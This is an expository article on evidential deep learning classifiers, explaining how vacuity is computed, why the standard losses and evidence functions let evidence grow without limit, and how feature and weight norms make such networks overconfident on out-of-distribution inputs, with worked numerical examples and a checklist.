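# Unbounded evidence in evidential classifiers and overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs

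## How an evidential classifier expresses confidence

An evidential classifier is a neural network that outputs, for each class k, a non-negative number e_k, called evidence, which represents how strongly the input supports that class. The network's confidence depends on the total evidence across classes. A large total means the answer is well supported, and a total near zero means the network has no basis for an answer. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method, and training such networks is called evidential deep learning (EDL) after the paper's title.

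Much of the appeal of evidential classifiers is that they need less computation. Other ways of measuring a network's uncertainty train several networks, or run one network many times with random changes, and compare the answers. An evidential classifier gives its answer and its confidence in a single pass. However, common training losses reward ever more evidence for the correct class, and a network that has learned to produce large amounts of evidence for familiar inputs can do the same for unfamiliar ones.

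### What a softmax output leaves out

An ordinary classifier's final layer outputs K raw numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and so do logits of 20 and 20. The softmax therefore removes any information that the overall level of the logits may have carried about how familiar the input was.

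An even split can therefore have two different causes, which the user cannot tell apart from the probabilities alone. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of the field by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), describes two classes whose training points form overlapping clusters. For a new point in the overlap, 50/50 is the right output because examples of both classes lie there and more data would not separate them (aleatoric uncertainty). But the network may also output 50/50 because it lacks the information to choose, which more data could supply (epistemic uncertainty).

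A softmax network can assign a high probability to one class for an unfamiliar input, rather than splitting the probability evenly. Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on the MNIST handwritten digits and showed it a 1 rotated in steps. The softmax network classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability in both ranges.

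### Evidence, Dirichlet strength and vacuity

An evidential classifier outputs a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of them. The distribution is a Dirichlet, which has one positive parameter alpha_k per class. Its density at the probabilities p_1 to p_K is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(alpha_k − 1). When every parameter is 1, the density is flat, so all sets of class probabilities are equally plausible. Larger parameters concentrate the density.

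Before a coin is tossed, a flat Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1) describes its chance of heads. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29. Under Bayes' rule, each toss adds 1 to the matching parameter, so fifty heads and fifty tails give (51, 51). The average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation has dropped to 0.05. A softmax output corresponds only to the average, so it would be the same before and after the tosses.

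Evidence corresponds to the tosses, which is why Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, describe Dirichlet parameters as pseudo-counts of observed samples. They are only pseudo-counts because the network computes e_k from the input with its learned weights, without counting any samples. An output of 50 does not mean that the training set contained fifty similar images.

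The remaining quantities follow from e_k by arithmetic. Sensoy and colleagues took them from subjective logic, a formalism for reasoning under uncertainty that gives each class a belief mass and keeps back an uncertainty mass for "I do not know". All these masses add up to one. Their worked example has ten classes and 40 units of evidence, all for one class:

| Quantity | Formula | Supported class | Each of the other nine |
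|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | e_k | 40 | 0 |
| Dirichlet parameter | alpha_k = e_k + 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Belief mass | e_k / S | 0.80 | 0 |
| Expected probability | alpha_k / S | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The Dirichlet strength S is the sum of all the parameters, which equals the total evidence plus K, here 40 + 10 = 50. The uncertainty mass is u = K/S = 10/50 = 0.2. Later papers, including *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023), call it vacuity. Each class's expected probability is its belief mass plus an equal share of the vacuity, which adds the extra 0.2/10 = 0.02.

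If the 40 units of evidence are split evenly between two classes, each of the two has an expected probability of 0.42. The answer is ambiguous, but vacuity stays at 0.2. With no evidence at all, every class gets 0.1 and vacuity rises to 1. The classifier can therefore express ambiguity and ignorance separately, provided that the network outputs the right amounts of evidence.

As evidence grows, vacuity falls quickly at first and then flattens out. With ten classes, 10 units of evidence give a vacuity of 10/20 = 0.50, 100 units give 10/110 = 0.09, and 1,000 units give 10/1,010 = 0.01. Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. Forty units of evidence give a vacuity of 0.2 with ten classes but 0.96 with a thousand, so a cut-off chosen for one problem does not carry over to another.

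### Turning logits into evidence

An evidential classifier converts its logits, which can be negative, into evidence using a function that never returns a negative number. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) list three common choices for a logit o: ReLU, max(0, o); softplus, log(1 + exp(o)); and the exponential, exp(o).

| Logit | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
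|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.01 | 148 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 22,026 |

A logit of 10 gives about 10 units of evidence under ReLU or softplus and about 22,000 under the exponential. If the other nine classes contribute almost no evidence, vacuity is 0.5 with ReLU or softplus and about 0.0005 with the exponential. Raising a large logit by 1 adds one unit of evidence under ReLU or softplus but multiplies the evidence by 2.7 under the exponential.

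The exponential is favored because networks learn better with it. During training, the correction that reaches a logit is proportional to the slope of the evidence function at that point. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative logits, so a training image whose logits are all negative contributes nothing to learning. Pandey and Yu say such images fall in the zero-evidence region, and they prove that the exponential gives larger updates for them than softplus or ReLU. The problem can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a ReLU version reached 36%, almost 40 points below a softmax network. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024), most recent work prefers softplus or the exponential. Of the three functions, however, the exponential also inflates evidence fastest.

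The demonstration notebook for the 2018 paper *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* suggests trying the exponential first on new datasets, and clips the logits to between −10 and 10 before applying it. This caps the evidence at 22,026 units per class, but with ten classes that cap is far too high to keep vacuity away from zero.

### Unfamiliar inputs and how to score their detection

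An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting OOD inputs, gives the example of a car shown to an animal classifier. In this scheme, a blurry photograph of a dog still counts as ID if the
network has learned the dog class. The benchmark also separates near-OOD inputs from far-OOD inputs, which are easier to detect. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and pictures of digits or textures are far-OOD.

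A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. For an evidential classifier, the natural score is vacuity. Suppose the detector receives twenty ID inputs and four OOD inputs. Ten of the ID inputs have a vacuity of 0.05, nine have 0.20 and one has 0.50. The OOD inputs have vacuities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90.

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The example has 4 OOD inputs and 20 ID inputs, which make 80 pairs. The OOD input at 0.10 scores higher than ten ID inputs, the one at 0.30 scores higher than nineteen, and the other two score higher than all twenty. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 69 of the 80 pairs, giving an AUROC of 86%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%, as explained in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution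 Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the measure to this task.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the example, accepting 19 of the 20 ID inputs puts the threshold at 0.20. One of the four OOD inputs scores 0.10, which is below the threshold, so FPR95 is 25%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, uses this definition but warns that other studies set the threshold to detect 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs rejected. Zhang and colleagues, who treat OOD as the positive class, use this second definition. In the example, detecting at least 95% of the OOD inputs requires detecting all four. This lowers the threshold to 0.10, which also rejects 10 of the 20 ID inputs, so the same network has an FPR95 of 50%.

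Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every vacuity in the example by 100 changes neither result, but the highest vacuity would then be 0.009, and a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 would accept every input.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Sensoy and colleagues replaced LeNet's softmax with a ReLU and trained the network with a squared-error loss and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. They compared it with a softmax network, dropout (which switches off random units and averages over many runs), an ensemble of networks and several Bayesian networks. Accuracy did not fall much. On MNIST the evidential network scored 99.3%, against 99.4% for softmax. On a five-class version of CIFAR-10 it scored 83%, against 76% for softmax and 84% for the best of the other methods.

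Two experiments tested the networks on OOD inputs. In the first, networks trained on MNIST digits classified images of letters from notMNIST, so no digit could be the right answer. In the second, a larger LeNet was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship, truck) and tested on the other five (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer). In both experiments, the evidential network's probabilities were closer to evenly spread over the classes than those of any other network tested.

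The experiments measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the expected probabilities are more even. The competing methods had used entropy, so the choice was fair to them, but it did not test vacuity. A network that outputs 100 units of evidence for each of ten classes has maximum entropy but a vacuity of only 0.01. The experiments therefore show that the probabilities were relatively even on letters and unseen objects, but not whether the total evidence was low, which is what matters for a classifier whose confidence is calculated from that total.

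They also tested adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Dropout had the highest accuracy on the altered MNIST images, but its wrong predictions had high confidence, while the evidential network's wrong predictions had very high uncertainty.

That last result has not held up against stronger attacks. Kopetzki and colleagues tested four kinds of Dirichlet-based network, including the 2018 one, using projected gradient descent, which repeats such steps many times. None of the networks reliably flagged the altered images. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 method's area under the precision-recall curve for telling altered images from originals was between 42% and 49%, while guessing between equal groups gives about 50%. In one example, the network mistook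 altered pictures of a frog for a deer or a bird, and their Dirichlet strength was as high as the original's or higher. An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate directly. When Kopetzki and colleagues altered OOD images to make them look familiar, the 2018 method's detection score on the same measure fell from 80% to 35% at a moderate size of attack.

### What the definitions leave open

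The definitions require e_k to be non-negative, but none of them sets an upper limit or ties a unit of evidence to a number of training examples. A network can therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate, as happened on a small scale in the demonstration notebook. With ReLU evidence on MNIST, the training log shows test accuracy of 98.8% after both 20 and 50 passes through the training data, while the average total evidence for correctly classified test digits rose unevenly from 47 to 56. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* that existing EDL methods share this defect because they don't restrict the growth of evidence for the correct class.

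The definitions do not specify e_k away from the training data. Pandey and Yu write that a reasonable model should output zero evidence for OOD inputs, but Ulmer and colleagues point out that ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the training examples, does not reward this. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) conclude that standard EDL is systematically overconfident on OOD inputs. An image unlike anything in the training set may get 10 units of evidence or 1,000, and K/S will convert either number into a confidence even though no training examples support it.

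## Checking whether the training loss lets evidence grow without limit

Evidence can grow without limit during training when the loss has no minimum at a finite amount of evidence. A reader can check this by hand from the loss formula, by holding the evidence for the wrong classes fixed on one training example and increasing the evidence for the correct class. If the loss eventually starts to rise, training can settle at a finite level of evidence. If the loss only falls, further training adds more evidence, and the final level depends on when training stops or on settings unrelated to how much the network has learned.

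### The 2018 losses and the masked KL penalty

Sensoy and colleagues gave three ways to score a predicted Dirichlet distribution against a label. Below, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, p_k = alpha_k/S is the expected probability of class k, and alpha_c is the parameter of the correct class.

| Data term | What it computes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Squared distance between label and probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet | Sum over k of (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) |
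| Digamma cross-entropy | Negative log of the correct class's probability, averaged over the Dirichlet | ψ(S) − ψ(alpha_c) |
| Marginal likelihood | Negative log of the correct class's average probability | log S − log alpha_c |

The squared-error loss has an error part, (y_k − p_k)², which compares the expected probabilities with the label, and a variance part, p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1), which measures how spread out the Dirichlet is. The digamma function, ψ, is close to the logarithm for large numbers and rises by exactly 1/x between x and x + 1.

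Sensoy and colleagues chose squared error because the other two losses gave "excessively high belief masses" and less stable performance in their tests. They left the explanation to later work.

The training loss adds a penalty on evidence for wrong classes, the masked KL penalty, to the data term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match. The penalty replaces the correct class's parameter with 1, leaves the other parameters as they are, and measures the divergence of the result from the flat Dirichlet. Its coefficient rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because applying the full penalty from the start might flatten the output for images that the network would have learned to classify later.

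### When only the correct class has evidence

In the simplest case, the network assigns a training image e units of evidence for the correct class c and none for the others. Then alpha_c = e + 1, every other alpha_k is 1, and S = e + K.

Under squared error, the correct class's expected probability falls short of 1 by (K − 1)/S, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes has an expected probability of 1/S instead of 0. The error part is therefore (K − 1)²/S² + (K − 1)/S², which simplifies to K(K − 1)/S². The variance part is (K − 1)(2S − K)/(S²(S + 1)), which approaches 2(K − 1)/S² as S grows, so the total approaches (K − 1)(K + 2)/S². Both parts keep falling as evidence is added but never reach zero.

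For the digamma loss, stepping from alpha_c up to S gives the sum 1/alpha_c + 1/(alpha_c + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1), which has K − 1 terms. The marginal-likelihood loss equals log(1 + (K − 1)/alpha_c). Both approach (K − 1)/alpha_c, so they also fall forever, but much more slowly. With ten classes, the values are:

| Evidence | Vacuity | Squared error | Digamma | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
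| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.83 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.257 | 0.619 | 0.598 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0088 | 0.0858 | 0.0854 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |

Raising the evidence from 100 to 1,000 units cuts the squared-error loss by a factor of more than 80, to almost zero, while the two log-type losses keep about a tenth of their value. Training depends on the slope of the loss, meaning how much it falls per added unit of evidence. The slope of the log-type losses is about five times that of squared error at 100 units and about forty times at 1,000. This fits the "excessively high belief masses" that led Sensoy and colleagues to reject the log-type losses.

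The result also holds when the wrong classes have evidence. Pandey and Yu show that the slope of the digamma loss with respect to the correct class's evidence is always negative, because alpha_c is smaller than S. The slope of the marginal-likelihood loss is 1/S − 1/alpha_c, which is negative for the same reason.

The training loss lets evidence grow without limit because of the 1 in alpha_k = e_k + 1. The 1 keeps every wrong class's expected probability at 1/S or more, while the label sets that probability to 0, which it can reach only if S is infinite. To give the correct class a probability of 99%, a network needs 890 units of evidence with ten classes and 9,800 with a hundred. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) point out in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* that 100 units for one class out of a hundred, with none for the rest, give a probability of only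 about 0.5. They find this counter-intuitive and replace the 1 with an adjustable constant λ. The error part of the loss then becomes K(K − 1)λ²/S², which is smaller when λ is below 1 but still keeps falling as S grows.

Other formulations make the constant optional. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) describes a version with alpha_k = e_k. If the evidence function is the exponential, the marginal-likelihood loss becomes the ordinary softmax cross-entropy, which depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies all the evidence by the same factor without changing the loss. The loss therefore does not directly reward higher total evidence, nor does it limit the total.

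Pandey and Yu prove that the squared-error loss always lies between 0 and 2, but this limits the penalty for a mistake, not the evidence the network can output. Squared error inflates evidence the most slowly of the three losses, but it also weakens learning. With exponential evidence on CIFAR-100, a hard dataset, their network reached 43% accuracy with squared error and 76% with either of the other two losses.

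### What the three propositions guarantee

Sensoy and colleagues supported their choice of squared error with three propositions. They state that the variance part is smaller than the error part for every class (Proposition 1), so fitting the label takes priority over narrowing the distribution. They also state that the error part falls when the correct class gains evidence and rises when it loses some (Proposition 2), and that the error part falls when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some (Proposition 3).

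These properties are desirable in a loss for training a classifier. But Proposition 2 holds at any level of evidence, so no finite amount of evidence minimizes the error part. The proposition is true because adding evidence to the correct class increases S and leaves every wrong class's parameter unchanged, which shrinks every wrong class's probability.

The paper comes close to this conclusion. It notes that a network can fit the data well with arbitrarily large evidence for all classes, provided the correct class gets most of it. It then argues that the loss narrows the distribution only when the added evidence improves the fit. But for a correctly classified image, adding evidence for the correct class always improves the fit, so this condition doesn't limit how large that evidence can grow.

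### Images with conflicting labels

People sometimes label near-identical images differently because the images are ambiguous. Suppose a share q_k of such images carries label k. Apart from a constant, the average squared-error loss is then the sum over k of (q_k − p_k)², plus the same variance part as before. The network can bring the sum to zero by setting each p_k to q_k. Only the variance part then remains, and it falls as S grows.

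With two classes and a 60/40 split, the variance part of the loss is 0.48/(S + 1), which falls from 0.044 at S = 10 to 0.0005 at S = 1,000. Training therefore makes the network ever more certain that the split is exactly 60/40. This happens even if the network has seen only ten such images, because the formula does not include the number of images. The digamma loss has the same effect, but the marginal-likelihood loss depends only on the expected probabilities, so every S that allows the right split gives the same loss.

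As S goes to infinity with the proportions fixed, a Dirichlet approaches a Dirac distribution, which has all its mass on a single point. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) proves that when a loss is averaged over the predicted distribution and has no regulariser, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise it by outputting Dirac distributions. The theorem covers a broad family of distributions, not only Dirichlets. It proves only that one of the minimisers has this form, but in the paper's experiments ordinary training does find such solutions.

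The result carries over to other tasks. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses clicks to predict distributions for the relevance of search results. The conditions of the earlier proofs do not entirely apply there, but its objective is also maximised by Dirac distributions, which two-class Dirichlets approach as they narrow. The paper concludes that we should not expect minimising such a loss to give the distribution the right width.

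### Why the masked KL penalty does not stop the growth

The masked KL penalty sets the correct class's parameter to 1, so the penalty's slope with respect to that class's evidence is exactly zero. In the clean case above, where the wrong classes have no evidence, all the parameters in the penalty are 1, and the penalty is zero whether the correct class has 10 units of evidence or 10 million. The correct class was deliberately left out so that the penalty would remove misleading evidence without opposing the data term. A full KL penalty, which includes the correct class, opposes the data term and gives evidence a finite target.

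A larger penalty coefficient does not limit evidence for the correct class, because the penalty's slope with respect to that evidence is zero. It does push harder against evidence for the wrong classes, which can damage the rest of what the network learns because the classes share weights. Chen and colleagues trained the 2018 method on CIFAR-10 with constant coefficients. Accuracy was 90% without the penalty, 75% with a coefficient of 1, and 33% with a coefficient of about 5. Pandey and Yu trained on CIFAR-100 with the marginal-likelihood loss and a coefficient of 1. After 200 passes through the data, 59% of the training images had almost no evidence for any class in the softplus version, as did all 50,000 in the ReLU version. The penalty can thus push evidence to zero for images that the network should have learned.

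The penalty indirectly lowers the correct class's evidence. Chen and colleagues measured average evidence on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty, for both the 2018 method and their own version, which drops the variance part and sets λ to 0.8. All four networks used softplus.

| Loss | Masked KL | Correct class | Wrong classes, total | OOD images, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 squared error | Yes | 283 | 1.7 | 29 |
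| 2018 squared error | No | 1,123 | 49 | 471 |
| No variance part, λ = 0.8 | Yes | 70 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| No variance part, λ = 0.8 | No | 830 | 32 | 302 |

In the 2018 method, the penalty cut average evidence for the correct class from 1,123 units to 283, and for the wrong classes from 49 to 1.7. Chen and colleagues explain that the loss acts on probabilities, so the correct class needs less evidence when the wrong classes have less. The averages support this, giving the correct class a probability of about 95% without the penalty and about 96% with it. The loss still rewarded increasing the correct class's evidence.

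The effect on OOD images matters to anyone who uses a fixed cut-off, because an average of 29 units of evidence corresponds to a vacuity of 0.26, and 471 units to 0.02. But the penalty did not improve the ranking. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the area under the precision-recall curve was 82.3% with the penalty and 84.5% without it.

The penalty usually sets no limit on evidence, but it does for ambiguous images. If near-identical images carry different labels, each of those classes is the wrong one for some of the images, so the penalty acts on the evidence for all of them. The penalty grows roughly with the logarithm of the evidence while the variance part of the loss shrinks towards zero, so the total loss has a finite minimum. The 2018 loss can therefore leave ambiguous training images with moderate evidence while the evidence for clean ones keeps growing. Vacuity then partly measures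 ambiguity, although it is meant to measure unfamiliarity.

Other penalties on wrong classes need the same check. Pandey and Yu list two: the total evidence for wrong classes, and their total belief mass, which is that evidence divided by S. Only the second has a slope in the correct class's evidence, because S includes that evidence, although Pandey and Yu state that neither does. If the wrong classes have W units of evidence in total, the second penalty is W/S and its slope is −W/S². The network can reduce this penalty by adding evidence for the correct class, so the penalty makes that evidence grow faster.

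Tang and colleagues argue that because the masked KL penalty leaves out evidence for the correct class, training increases that evidence by enlarging features and weights.

### How fast evidence grows

A loss with no finite minimum may not cause trouble if evidence grows slowly enough. The growth rate depends on both the loss and the evidence function, and we can estimate it with an idealised calculation. Suppose training can freely change the logit of one isolated example, and the logit moves at a speed equal to the downward slope of the loss. This is gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent. Let t be training time, and let e be large enough that S and alpha_c are both close to e.

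With ReLU or softplus, a large logit and its evidence are nearly equal, so evidence grows at the speed given by the slope:

- For squared error, de/dt = 2(K − 1)(K + 2)/e³. Multiplying by e³ and integrating gives e⁴ = 8(K − 1)(K + 2)t, so evidence grows as t^(1/4).
- For the two log-type losses, de/dt = (K − 1)/e². This gives e³ = 3(K − 1)t, so evidence grows as t^(1/3).

With the exponential, the slope of the evidence function equals the evidence e. This slope enters twice, first when the slope of the loss passes back to the logit and again when the change in the logit changes the evidence, so both speeds are multiplied by e². Squared error then gives de/dt = 2(K − 1)(K + 2)/e, and the log-type losses give de/dt = K − 1, a constant.

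| Loss | Evidence function | Growth | Extra training time for ten times the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ReLU or softplus | t^(1/4) | 10,000-fold |
| Digamma or marginal likelihood | ReLU or softplus | t^(1/3) | 1,000-fold |
| Squared error | Exponential | t^(1/2) | 100-fold |
| Digamma or marginal likelihood | Exponential | t | 10-fold |

The choice of evidence function matters more here than the choice of loss. Squared error with the exponential increases evidence faster than a log-type loss with softplus. Pandey and colleagues recommend the combination in the last row because it gives a stronger learning signal. They show that at high evidence its gradient becomes identical to that of softmax cross-entropy, which also makes logits keep growing.

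Pandey and colleagues trained a network with the marginal-likelihood loss to restore damaged photographs of faces by choosing among 1,024 stored image components. Without a penalty on wrong classes, vacuity stayed between about 0.0015 and 0.005 for all its choices, including the wrong ones. With 1,024 classes, that corresponds to a Dirichlet strength of roughly 200,000 to 680,000.

In real training, evidence can grow more slowly or more quickly than these rates. In the 2018 demonstration notebook, it grew by a factor of 1.19 between 20 and 50 passes, whereas the two rates for ReLU would have given 1.26 or 1.36. Sensoy and colleagues and many later researchers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. When gradients shrink, Adam's steps shrink less than those of plain gradient descent, which can make evidence grow faster than the rates in the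 table. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting the evidence of a particular network.

### Whether dropping the variance part helps

Chen and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to the variance term in the squared-error loss. A Dirichlet has zero variance only with infinite evidence, so they argue that minimizing this term pushes the evidence toward infinity throughout training. They drop the term and compute the loss from the expected probabilities alone.

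The argument is correct, but it applies equally to the error part, which they keep. At large S, the variance part is 2(K − 1)/S² of a total loss of (K − 1)(K + 2)/S², a share of 2/(K + 2). That share is half with two classes, a sixth with ten and 2% with a hundred. In the idealised calculation with ten classes, dropping the variance part lowers the evidence after a given training time by about 4% with softplus and 9% with the exponential.

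Their measurements also indicate that the loss still pushes evidence up. With neither the variance part nor the masked KL penalty, evidence averaged 830 units for the correct class and 302 for OOD images. Among the networks with the penalty, the drop from 283 to 70 units is much larger than the calculation predicts, but those networks also differ in λ, so the variance part may not be the cause.

In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues removed only the variance part, and the average area under the precision-recall curve for OOD detection went from 82.32% to 82.36%. With the masked KL penalty already removed, dropping the variance part raised the average from 84.5% to 85.1%. The scores varied by around one point between runs, so either change could be noise.

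Dropping the variance term makes a more basic difference for ambiguous images. Once the expected probabilities match the split of the labels, more evidence no longer lowers the loss. But the loss doesn't determine the amount of evidence either, since any S that allows the right split gives the same loss.

### What slows growth in practice

Evidence does not reach infinity in any real network. Several features of ordinary training hold it back, but they set its level by accident.

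Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The gradient of the loss also shrinks as evidence grows, so weight decay eventually balances it and evidence stops growing. A toy model of this adds (c/2)o² to the squared-error loss, where o is the correct class's logit and c is the strength of the decay. With ten classes and a linear output, evidence settles at about 31 units when c is 0.0001 and at about 113 when c is 0.000001. The same familiar example then has a vacuity of 0.24 or 0.08, depending on a setting that practitioners usually choose for accuracy.

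Under early stopping, the amount of evidence depends on how long training runs. With a log-type loss and an exponential evidence function, stopping after 50 passes through the data instead of 200 would produce about a quarter as much evidence. The stopping point usually depends on held-out accuracy, which can level off long before evidence does.

Clipping the logits puts a hard limit on evidence, but researchers do it for numerical reasons. Chen and colleagues use the same limits as the 2018 notebook and say that this prevents overflow. Beyond the upper limit the gradient is zero, so evidence stops growing, but by then vacuity is already close to zero. Familiar images that reach the limit all get the same evidence, and an unfamiliar image can reach it too.

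The most important limit on evidence comes from the network using the same weights for every training example. Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that has learned to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. A 6 can contain the same circle, so training on images of 6 pushes the network to derive less evidence from circles. The evidence a pattern produces therefore depends on how well it separates the classes. But they add that when such counter-examples are few, reducing the evidence may raise the overall loss, so the network keeps it. Counter-examples also can't limit the evidence from a pattern that occurs in only one training class, even if that pattern later appears in an OOD image.

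*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues more generally that most methods have parameters that directly influence how much epistemic uncertainty they report, which makes the amount largely arbitrary. Unlike the split between labels, epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data, so there is no true value to train against. For example, if weight decay stops a network's evidence at 100 units, its vacuity may still rank inputs usefully, but the value of 0.09 has no independent meaning.

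### A checklist for reading a loss

You can run this check without a trained network by setting the evidence by hand, computing the loss and printing its gradient with respect to the correct class's evidence.

1. Give the correct class 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units and the other classes none, using the method's own offset and number of classes. If the loss falls every time, look for a minimum further out by examining the formula as evidence goes to infinity. If there is none, the loss sets no finite target.
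2. If the loss does turn upwards, find the evidence at which it turns and see how far that level moves when the penalty's coefficient changes.
3. Differentiate each penalty with respect to the correct class's evidence, including any dependence through S. A positive slope opposes growth, a slope of zero has no direct effect, and a negative slope adds to the growth.
4. Repeat the test with conflicting labels. Fix the expected probabilities at a 60/40 split, average the loss over both labels and raise S.
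5. Note how quickly the loss falls and which evidence function the network uses. A log-type loss with an exponential is the fastest combination of those above.
6. If a trained network's evidence seems to have settled, train it for twice as long or change the weight decay. If the level moves while accuracy does not, the training settings are determining the confidence.

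## Tracing confidence on unfamiliar inputs to the size of the features

Increasing the evidence for training examples does no harm by itself. A classifier could output 1,000 units of evidence for every familiar image and still be trustworthy, as long as it outputs almost none for unfamiliar ones. The increase is a problem when it comes from a change that affects every input, which can easily happen with the usual last layer.

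### How a linear last layer turns size into evidence

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. For each class, it multiplies the feature vector f by a weight vector w_k and adds a bias b_k. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the product in terms of lengths and an angle. With the bias added, the logit is:

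o_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖f‖ × cos θ_k + b_k

Here ‖w_k‖ is the weight norm, ‖f‖ is the feature norm and θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine measures how well the features match the pattern in the class's weights, and the norms measure only size.

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so if a logit keeps growing, the growth must eventually come from the weight norm, the feature norm or the bias. None of these is specific to familiar images. If training doubles the weights of the last layer, every input's logits double, apart from the bias. Growth in feature norms can also extend to every input. Since max(0, ca) = c × max(0, a) for any positive c, doubling the weights of an earlier layer doubles the features of every input in a ReLU network without biases. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from the training data, cancels such a change in the layer before it, but its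 adjustable gain can have the same effect.

Suppose a ten-class network with exponential evidence gives a familiar image a logit of 4 for one class and an unfamiliar image a logit of 2, with almost no evidence for the other classes. Their vacuities are 0.15 and 0.57. Doubling all logits lowers the vacuities to 0.003 and 0.15, so the unfamiliar image now has the vacuity that the familiar one had before. Their order has not changed, so AUROC would not reveal the problem, but a fixed cut-off that accepted the familiar image before would now accept the unfamiliar one too.

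An unfamiliar input can also get more evidence than a familiar one if it strongly activates an irrelevant feature. Suppose a network has two feature units, one for wheels and one for blue backgrounds. Trucks often appear under blue skies, so the weights for "truck" are 2 for wheels and 0.2 for blue. A photograph of a truck activates the units at 3 and 1, which gives a logit of 6.2. A close-up of blue cloth activates them at 0 and 40, which gives a logit of 8. The cloth's feature vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with the truck weights, against 0.98 for the real truck, but the cloth still gets more evidence for "truck" because its vector is almost thirteen times as long.

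### The far-away theorem and its evidential version

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the magnitude of an input alone can make a softmax classifier arbitrarily confident. Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, within each of which the logits are a linear function of the input x plus a constant, Vx + a. This holds for networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with max or average pooling.

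Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit is a straight line in α:

o_k = s_k α + a_k

The slope s_k is the product of x with row k of V. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others grows at a constant rate, so its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that V have no identical rows, since two classes could otherwise tie, and it then holds for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, a common way to soften probabilities, does not help because the gap still grows without limit. The outputs of radial-basis networks shrink with distance from the training points, so their probabilities become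 nearly equal far away.

The same argument applies to evidence, except that the signs of the slopes now matter, because evidence depends on the logits themselves and not just on their differences:

- If at least one slope is positive, the evidence for that class tends to infinity and vacuity tends to 0.
- If all slopes are negative, the evidence for every class tends to 0 and vacuity tends to 1.
- If the largest slope is exactly zero, evidence levels off at a constant.

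In a three-class network with softplus evidence, for example, the logits along direction A might eventually be 2α − 3, α + 1 and 4 − α, so two slopes are positive. Along direction B they might be 4 − α, 1 − 2α and 2 − 0.5α, so all three slopes are negative.

| α | A: total evidence | A: vacuity | A: softmax confidence | B: total evidence | B: vacuity | B: softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
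| 5 | 13.3 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
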